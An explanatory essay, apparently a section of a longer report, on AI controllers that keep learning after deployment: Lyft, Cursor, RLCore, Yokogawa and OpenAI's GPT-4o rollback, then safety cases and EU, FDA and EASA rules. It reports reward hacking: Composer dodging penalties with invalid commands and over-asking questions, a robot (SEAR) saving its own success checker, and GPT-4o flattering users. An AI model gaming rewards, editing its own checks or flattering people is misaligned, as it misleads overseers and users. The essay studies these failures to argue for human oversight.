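Every few seconds, the ride-hailing company Lyft matches its waiting riders with available drivers by picking the set of pairs with the highest total score. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft began learning those scores from live results. Lyft started the work in early 2020 and finished the rollout in late 2021.

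The program learns V(s), the amount that a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of that starting point is $225. Each trip then adjusts it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination and d is the length of the trip. The update resembles Q-learning, except that it values situations instead of actions. Suppose the driver takes a $45 ride to a part of San Francisco whose discounted value is $210. The bracket is 45 + 210 − 225 = 30, so with a step size of 0.01 the Oakland value rises by 30 cents. A driver who waits earns nothing, and every four seconds of waiting lowers the value a little.

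The program scores a possible match with almost the same bracketed expression, adjusted for cancellations. From Oakland, a $20 ride to a suburb worth $190 scores −15, while a $15 ride to a district worth $235 scores +25. The program therefore favours the ride with the lower fare, because it leaves the driver in a more valuable area.

Lyft calculates each value from a short list of factors, such as map square, time of day and type of vehicle. Neural networks could capture finer detail, but Azagirre and colleagues considered them not transparent enough to use in real time for such a critical component. With Lyft's method, an engineer can draw the values on a city map and look for neighbourhoods where they seem wrong. In Miami, the values visibly rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to about that level a few days later.

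Restoring the previous week's snapshot on New Year's Eve would have erased that adaptation. The paper does not mention snapshots or rollback, but Lyft's older matching program was available as a fallback, and Lyft switched back to it many times during the trial.

### Switchback experiments

Companies usually test a new program by giving it to half their users and comparing the two halves. This does not work for matching riders with drivers, because both halves share the same drivers. If the new program spreads drivers better across the city, riders in the other half benefit too, which biases the comparison. In a switchback experiment, everyone in a city instead uses one program for a block of time and then switches to the other.

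Lyft split each week into blocks of time and grouped them into neighbouring pairs. It chose at random whether the learner or the old program ran first in each pair. The following week it swapped the two programs in every block, so that both ran at the same busy and quiet times. Each region had its own random schedule.

Drivers don't return to their old positions when the program changes. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft needed blocks of more than four hours, and it discarded the data on either side of each switch. Over four weeks, a region provides 672 one-hour blocks but only 112 six-hour blocks, and dropping three hours from each six-hour block would leave half the data. Lyft ran the experiment for a month across all its regions.

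The dosing plant could run a similar experiment, since the organic carbon reading on Liu's pilot also took about three hours to settle. But the experiment would not detect slow damage, such as the learner fouling the filter over several weeks, because the filter would be just as dirty during the old program's blocks.

In Lyft's experiment, the share of ride requests for which the program found no driver fell by 13%. Cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. Lyft also reports more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. That figure comes from what Azagirre and colleagues call "our internal estimation models"; the experiment did not measure a year of revenue.

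The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning in service. It compared the learner with Lyft's existing method, which Azagirre and colleagues describe as myopic, and not with a frozen copy of the learned values. Unlike the existing method, the new program both looked ahead and updated constantly. Other ride-hailing systems already looked ahead using values trained on past data and left unchanged for perhaps a week. A third set of blocks running frozen values would have separated the two effects.

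Azagirre and colleagues write that "it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself", and suggest that this is one reason so few companies use such algorithms in critical operations. Their own experience partly supports this distrust. An early version ignored some complications of the real market and recommended poor matches in a nontrivial number of cases. The learner also responds to changes that other teams make. If another department altered its driver bonuses, for example, drivers would move and the learned values would change. An engineer investigating a strange value would therefore need a record of recent changes elsewhere in the company.

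### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab is a model in the Cursor code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions. Cursor Tab controls no physical plant, but it is relevant here because its makers have documented an unusually short update cycle.

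Their simplified example of a reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns most by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

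The training method needs users' responses to the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect new responses before it can take the next training step. Rolling out a checkpoint and gathering the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor can update Tab on a two-hour cycle because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 a second. A waterworks that collects one episode an hour would need 206 days to detect a fall of a twentieth of a standard deviation. Tab receives that many requests in about a second, although many come from the same programmers, so they are not independent, and Tab does not show a suggestion for every request. A plant that copied this cycle would change its policy on the evidence of one or two episodes.

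Cursor's new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49, so the benefit to programmers is fewer interruptions. Cursor does not say how it ran the comparison, and, as with Lyft, there is no frozen model trained on the same kind of data to compare with.

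### Two loopholes in Cursor's Composer

The account of Tab does not discuss what happens when an update makes the model worse. Cursor says more about updates to Composer, a larger model that writes and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company produces a new checkpoint about every five hours. Engineers run each one through a set of tests and deploy it only if they find no significant regressions. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

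Live training also taught Composer two bad habits. One was issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to issue a correctly formatted command to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so those examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and penalising them.

Orseau and Armstrong warned that deleting interrupted episodes can bias a learner, and Composer shows a similar bias in a commercial product. A waterworks could introduce the same bias by dropping every hour with an invalid sensor reading. If a heavy dose sometimes clogged the sensor, the worst hours of overdosing would disappear from the training data.

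The second habit was asking too many questions. Composer's reward depended partly on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask for clarification instead of attempting risky edits. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Rollback alone would not have solved either problem, because further training with the same reward and filter would have produced the same behavior.

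### RLCore's water-treatment product

RLCore launched RLTune for water and wastewater plants in June 2026. According to the company, the product learns continuously from the live plant, stays within limits that operators set, logs operating data and lets operators override it at any time. It runs on the plant's premises. According to RLCore's product page, *RL Tune*, the software adjusts setpoints, the target values that the plant's existing control system maintains. That system therefore stays in place and can take over if someone turns the learner off.

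Martha White, the company's chief technology officer, told WaterWorld that the software does not learn directly from what operators do when they take manual control, but only through the historical data used in its warm-up. This should keep emergency overrides from biasing the policy, but the software also does not directly learn what the operators knew. Ganesh Rao, the chief executive, gave the example of an operator knowing that a football game will raise the load on the system, which is information the software lacks.

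An override stops a bad policy from acting but doesn't change its parameters, so the same policy resumes when the operator hands back control. RLCore's launch announcement and product page mention guardrails, audits, logging and overrides, but not saved copies of the parameters or a way to restore them.

All the published savings figures come from RLCore or its partners. The launch announcement gives savings of 15–25% on chemicals and energy. RLCore reports using 13% less coagulant at Drayton Valley and 47% less of the chemical used in a scrubber at the utility EPCOR. *From Research to Reality*, from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), reports an efficiency gain of 10–20% a year and says the technology is active in three plants. None of these sources states the baseline for the savings. The announcement also lists a "95% increase in response time", which presumably means a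 faster response, although the phrase would normally mean a slower one.

The missing baseline matters for coagulant because a cleaner river needs less of it. A 13% saving could come partly from drier weather, as could the improved rewards on Liu's pilot. Some of the company's figures are forecasts. Rao told WaterWorld that a simulation predicted savings of 15% or 20% on a new customer's power bill of about $250,000 a month, and that even 5% would be welcome.

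### Yokogawa's fixed policy

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, sells AI control as a standard part of its CENTUM system. The version that includes it went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to the company's press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The AI control uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

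Yokogawa (2022) describes its first long trial, at a chemical plant owned by JSR. The controller operated valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain and snow disturbed the column, and conventional automatic control did not work well enough, so experienced operators had previously set the valves by hand.

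The engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller in it. They then checked the controller's behavior against past operating records, including records of times when problems had occurred. Next, they fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the valves only after these steps. The plant kept its interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency shutdown equipment. The team also installed data-logging software and planned in advance what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

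The controller ran the column for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. All the product met the shipping standard, and Yokogawa says basically no human intervention was needed. The whole project took 18 months.

After a scheduled shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, and the plant then adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown.

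That phrase is the best evidence that the policy is fixed in operation. Neither statement says outright that learning is off, but both describe learning in the simulator, before the checks, and neither describes plant data changing the model afterwards. The 2026 product seems to follow the same pattern. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, says that the software trains on a simulator and that the plant's operator evaluates the model before it enters service. It also reports that staff at the original plant can simply stop the AI and return to normal control.

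For a fixed policy, the installation file serves as the snapshot, and a log of inputs and actions is enough to reconstruct any decision. Yokogawa reports that its controller used 40% less steam than manual control. The comparison covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level in one column, and the company does not say how it allowed for differences in weather or output between the two periods.

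### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The model did not learn continuously; OpenAI trained and tested the update before releasing it to everyone over two days. The case is still useful because *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a dated account of a rollback in a very large service.

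The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally scored well on stored test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

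The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them and will pass a test that counts approval. A stuck turbidity sensor at the dosing plant causes the same problem, because the learner and the update check both use its readings.

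The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI therefore detected the problem about three days after the release began and finished reversing it after about five.

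OpenAI could easily choose which snapshot to restore. The previous version was intact and had been serving the same users until that Thursday, so there was little doubt that it would still work. A service that updated every two hours would have gone through about 36 more versions in the three days before detection, each trained on responses to the one before. The dosing controller would have gone through 259,200. In either case, an engineer would have to find out which version the trouble began with before choosing a snapshot.

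### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues cite Lyft and Cursor Tab to support their position that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. They limit the claim to what they call measurable deployment, where a reward signal is still available in service and the best policy is impractical to find because the world is too complex for the controller's size, data or computing time. A checkers program that has provably solved the game already has the best policy, so it can stop learning.

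Behdin and colleagues start from an earlier definition, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. If no policy available to the controller is best in every situation, any policy it settles on will eventually do worse than another it could have used. A controller that keeps using the reward can detect this and improve, so the best controller never stops learning. They demonstrate this by simulating a pendulum with a rusting joint, on which a frozen policy fails while a continual learner keeps up.

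The conclusion applies to the best possible learner, and a real one may still do worse than a frozen policy. Suppose a frozen policy's performance falls steadily by 12 points over a year, for an average loss of 6. A learner loses nothing to drift, but six times a year it makes a bad update that lowers its performance by 50 points until somebody reverses it. If each reversal takes five days, as OpenAI's did, the learner's average loss is 6 × 5 × 50 / 365 = 4.1 points, but if each takes ten days, the loss is 8.2 points, which is worse than the frozen policy's. These numbers are invented, and 30 days of very bad water would be worse for a waterworks than a year of slightly worse water, even if the average losses were equal. The value of continued learning depends partly on how quickly an operator can detect and undo a bad update.

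#### The case for frozen, tested policies

Behdin and colleagues raise the main safety objection themselves. Engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, list the ways it fails and establish the limits of its performance before it goes into service. None of this applies to a policy that changes once it is in service.

They reply that a fixed policy is no safer, because the world changes around it. Even a robot arm that repeats one movement loses accuracy as its joints wear. The policy then either performs worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. They also cite the large body of research on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is compatible with safety, and even necessary for it.

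Yokogawa's column is evidence against the strongest version of that reply. A single fixed policy appears to have controlled it through summer, winter and a round of plant modifications. Behdin and colleagues suggest that engineers ask three questions before investing in continual learning: whether a reward signal continues in service, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. The case for continual learning requires a yes to all three. At the column, performance seems not to have fallen without intervention, at least for a year. Although Yokogawa's results show that the policy was good enough, they cover only one column and don't rule out that a learner could have done better.

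A less strict opponent of learning in operation would allow updates, but only as tested releases. Behdin and colleagues would rather let the learner decide when and how to update. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, so the timing depends on what those people happen to know, and the policy gets worse until somebody notices.

The failures at Cursor and OpenAI are a strong argument for keeping people involved. In both cases, the model was improving according to a faulty reward, so nothing in that reward would have stopped a learner that controlled its own updates. Cursor's engineers found the loophole by watching how often Composer made edits, and at OpenAI the only warning before release came from a few uneasy testers. Behdin and colleagues partly address this problem by restricting their position to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". But an operator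 often cannot tell when this is no longer true, as with the stuck turbidity sensor.

#### Should checkpoints have versions?

Behdin and colleagues also urge engineers to treat checkpoints "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts". Taken literally, this advice would make most rollbacks impossible, because an operator would have no earlier version to restore.

Cursor Tab has a short update cycle, but Cursor rolls out each checkpoint as a separate model. Cursor has to know which checkpoint produced each response, because its training method needs data from the current policy. Each Composer checkpoint also has to pass tests individually.

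A milder reading fits better with the rest of their advice, which includes monitoring the live policy, evaluating it repeatedly and keeping fallback policies ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. On this reading, no checkpoint is final, but each can still be numbered and stored. For the dosing controller, this would take little storage and would not slow learning.

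## Safety cases, standards and law

Cursor can test a checkpoint and release it the same day because no outside body has to approve it, but the maker of a controller for drinking water, aircraft or insulin often has to convince a regulator or customer first. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. For the dosing plant, the top claim might be that the controller never makes the water unsafe. Engineers would split this into smaller claims, such as "the controller can handle muddy water", and support each with test results.

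Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, explain why learning undermines such an argument. A traditional safety case rests on predictions that engineers make during design, including that the same inputs will always produce the same outputs. If a prediction stops holding, they have to revisit the argument. A learning controller can start producing different outputs for the same inputs without any component failing. If engineers tested the muddy-water claim on Monday's version, their results describe that version and may not hold for Tuesday's.

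### Four claims about a controller that changes

Bragg and Habli propose a safety case that treats change as normal. The system must be acceptably safe in four situations, even if it sometimes loses some functions. In a safe configuration, the current version behaves safely. In a safe reconfiguration, the controller changes its behaviour in response to a reward or penalty without introducing a new hazard. If it cannot do that, it must make a safe transition (the third situation) to a fail-safe state (the fourth), a limited mode of operation that prevents harm.

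They do not specify what evidence would support the four claims, nor do they discuss snapshots or rollback. The table shows what each measure could contribute.

| Claim | Log | Snapshot | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe configuration | Shows how the running version has behaved | Ties test results to an exact version | Brings back a tested version |
| Safe reconfiguration | Records each update and the checks it passed | Lets engineers compare the controller before and after | Reverses a bad update, but only after it has acted |
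| Safe transition | Shows how earlier takeovers went | Adds little | Is itself a transition that needs testing |
| Fail-safe state | Shows how well the fallback has coped | Adds little | Helps only if the old version is safe under present conditions |

The measures support the first claim most strongly. Rollback is weak evidence for safe reconfiguration, the claim that updates introduce no new hazard, because it is needed only after an update has introduced one. An engineer who relies on rollback is instead claiming that any hazard will be brief, and needs a figure for how long detection takes. At the dosing plant, detection could take half an hour for a gross error or 51 days for a slight decline.

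Safe transition is easy to overlook, and an immediate handover is not always the safest. The X-15's yaw monitor, for example, removed the damping in the middle of a spin. Bragg and Habli describe a self-driving car that should keep control until its speed and surroundings allow a person to take over.

They also distinguish lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from leading indicators, which show that a system is moving towards danger. The dosing plant's log could supply several leading indicators, including how often operators override the controller and how far its proposed doses differ from the fallback's. Choosing good ones requires some understanding of how the learner behaves, which Bragg and Habli consider an unsolved problem.

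Engineers must also decide how tightly to limit learning. Limits can let them rule out some dangerous behaviour before installation, but they also restrict exploration. Bragg and Habli consider letting the system update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call "highly contentious". If a turbidity sensor were stuck, for instance, the controller would use the false readings as evidence in its safety case that the water was clear.

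### Recording what came before a failure

AMLAS-RL, developed by Imrie and colleagues, is a six-stage procedure for building a safety case, adapted from an existing method for machine learning from fixed datasets. Engineers define the safety requirements for the system, translate them for the learned component, plan the training and tests, train the policy, verify it, and integrate it into the full system. Each stage adds an argument and evidence to the safety case, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. A separate team writes the verification tests, which the developers do not see during training.

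Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The verifiers got similar results from 500 random trials. They then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, and the vehicle reached its goal 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.48 steps in unsafe zones. Both results missed the requirements, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the planning stage.

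The targeted trials were useful, but even the passing results are weaker than they look. The success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The average of 15.94 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed under 20, and a safety case needs the share of missions that exceeded that limit.

The final stage produces the log of erroneous behaviour, which records what the policy did when a failure was detected. An image classifier's log may need only one misread image and its wrong label, but Imrie and colleagues say a reinforcement-learning controller's log must cover sequences of states, because each action affects what happens next and a single step may look reasonable. Their example is a vehicle that earns a high reward but has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its cargo. Such a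 sequence can reveal reward hacking, where a policy scores well by doing something its designers did not want.

At the dosing plant, a hundred small cuts in the coagulant in a row may leave the filter unable to catch fine particles, even if each cut looks harmless while the water is clear. Organic carbon takes about three hours to level off after a change, so the log needs to include at least the 10,800 decisions before the alarm. A recorder that starts when the alarm sounds would capture only the consequences. If the plant already logs continuously, each entry in the log of erroneous behaviour can point to the relevant part of the continuous log.

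Under AMLAS-RL, a team should finish training and verification before deployment, but a controller that learns in service returns to the training stage at every update. The verifiers' plan for the vehicle took 5,750 simulated trials, including 5,000 to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, so it suits retraining no more than once a day.

### Which evidence survives an update

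In an October 2026 survey of robots that improve themselves, Luo and colleagues raise three questions that come up whenever such a system changes.

The first question is whether earlier safety evidence still applies. It may not, even if nobody has changed the safety limit itself. For example, if the safety case caps the scaled coagulant output, recalculating the normalisation statistics can double the dose that the same cap allows. Luo and colleagues recommend recording which checks engineers ran on which component versions, and marking a check as out of date when a component it depends on changes.

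For the dosing controller, every test of the policy would then be out of date within a second. A safety case for continuous learning therefore has to rest mostly on parts that do not learn, such as hard limits on the dose in physical units, the check that accepts or refuses updates, and the fallback controller. Engineers can test these once and retest them only when somebody changes them.

The survey's second question is who may change the safety limits. In ENPIRE, one of the systems it covers, AI coding agents modify a robot's training software but cannot alter its safety, reset and verification services. Another, RegenHarness, prevents the updating program from weakening the rule for accepting its updates. In a third system, SEAR, which lacked that separation, a simulated robot saved its own program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts that this program judged successful,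 91% were failures. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without such a program.

At the dosing plant, the learner should not have permission to change the dose limits, the reward formula or the alarm thresholds, and a rollback should leave these settings unchanged.

The third question is how engineers catch regressions, meaning cases that an earlier version handled and a later one does not. Luo and colleagues suggest re-running the same set of tests on each new version and after hardware changes. Testing updates before accepting them has helped in simulation, where a system called Robo-COP reached a success rate of 73.8% when it adopted only updates that it had verified as improvements, compared with 65.8% when it updated on a fixed schedule.

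Strict tests can also block useful learning. In a simplified pushing task that the survey describes, a cautious statistical test accepted none of the proposed updates, while a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, a learner that accepted every update improved more than learners using either test. Bad updates did no physical damage in that task, so the result is a poor reason to drop the tests at a waterworks. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred their requirements from known failures, and that nobody has yet tested those requirements over several generations of a self-revising physical system.

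### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places most of its technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The omnibus did not change the substance of the rules on logging, retention or continued learning.

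It did change the definition of a safety component, which now covers a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used only to optimise performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A dosing controller that saves coagulant optimises performance, but it would probably count if a mistake could send unsafe water to a town. If separate equipment shuts off the supply when the water turns cloudy, the controller's maker could argue that a mistake endangers nobody. Whether the controller counts is also uncertain because the original Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that the infrastructure does not need in order to function.

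A system already in use when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The omnibus does not specify whether a controller that has rewritten its own parameters has changed its design. A town-owned waterworks could face the 2030 deadline even if that question remains unresolved.

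The omnibus moved industrial machinery out of the main regime and obliged the European Commission to add matching requirements, including log retention, to the machinery regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Logs under the Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page lists three purposes the logs must serve: identifying situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation.

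The Act specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification. A waterworks could therefore record sensor readings and doses but no learning updates, and argue that it had logged the relevant events. That argument is weak for a learning controller, because one purpose of the logs is to help identify substantial modifications, and nobody can tell whether learning has substantially modified the system without a record of what it changed.

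Providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period.

Six months of the dosing controller's full log takes about 10 GB. Six months is long enough to investigate most of the declines considered earlier, but not a fall of a twentieth of a standard deviation, which takes 206 days to detect. The retention rule covers logs but not snapshots. An operator who kept six months of logs but deleted each snapshot after 30 days could not reconstruct the controller that ran in the second month. Keeping hourly snapshots for the same six months would take only another 5.3 GB.

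### Learning after sale

Article 15 of the Act requires makers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops, and makers must take suitable measures against any that remain. The dosing controller has such a loop, because a policy that stops dosing in winter collects only data about water without coagulant and then trains on it. It is less clear whether a lawyer would call a low dose a "biased output", since the phrase more easily fits unfair decisions about people.

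After any substantial modification, the Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 43*). Changes through continued learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*, on ai-act-law.eu, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

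No provider can list the parameter values that the dosing controller will have next year. A workable description would instead have to specify limits and procedures, such as the update rule, the largest permitted step size, the range of doses, the minimum performance on a fixed set of tests, and what happens when the controller fails a test. The technical documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. The provider could list rollback as one of the methods, so that returning to an earlier version would also be a planned change. Otherwise, an operator who restored a year-old version might have to show that the restoration was not a substantial modification.

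The operator also has to know how far it can modify the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, explains that someone who modifies a system may become its new provider and take on a provider's obligations. This could happen to a waterworks that widened the dose limits beyond the documented range. Under the omnibus, the original provider must then normally supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The omnibus does not mention training logs or snapshots, so a waterworks would do well to secure them by contract.

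The Act does not require the ability to roll back. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to halt it in a safe state, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as optional ways to make a system robust. A dosing controller with a good log, a documented plan for its updates and a reliable fallback could therefore comply without keeping old snapshots.

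### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets makers get approval for changes in advance. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, describes a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

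The second part must cover the data, the retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and the way updates reach users. The plan can include changes that software makes automatically, so a manufacturer could in principle write one for a learning insulin pump like the one Phan and colleagues simulated. The manufacturer would have to specify in advance what the pump may learn and which tests each change must pass. Such a plan suits a device that updates every few months much better than one that updates after every dose, because each change needs evidence before patients receive it.

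The law behind these plans lets the FDA demand performance requirements, and notification when a device does not work as intended under its plan. It does not require manufacturers to be able to restore an earlier version. They can include rollback in the plan and have good reason to, because a patient may depend on the device while engineers look for the fault.

### Aviation in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a stricter position in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The guidance excludes learning in operation and covers only models that engineers train beforehand and freeze by the time of approval. EASA also asks applicants to provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. An airline could still use flight recordings to train a better version on the ground, but the new version would need approval as a change to the aircraft.

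Under this approach, the controller does not learn in flight, so engineers never need to roll back in-flight learning. They still need strict control over which approved version each aircraft carries.

The EU's AI rules apply to aviation indirectly. The omnibus requires the Commission to take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on logging and feedback loops, when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. If the Commission ever writes rules for an aircraft controller that learns in flight, it will therefore have to consider what the controller records and how the controller's outputs affect what it learns. The omnibus requirement does not itself create a route to approval for such a controller.
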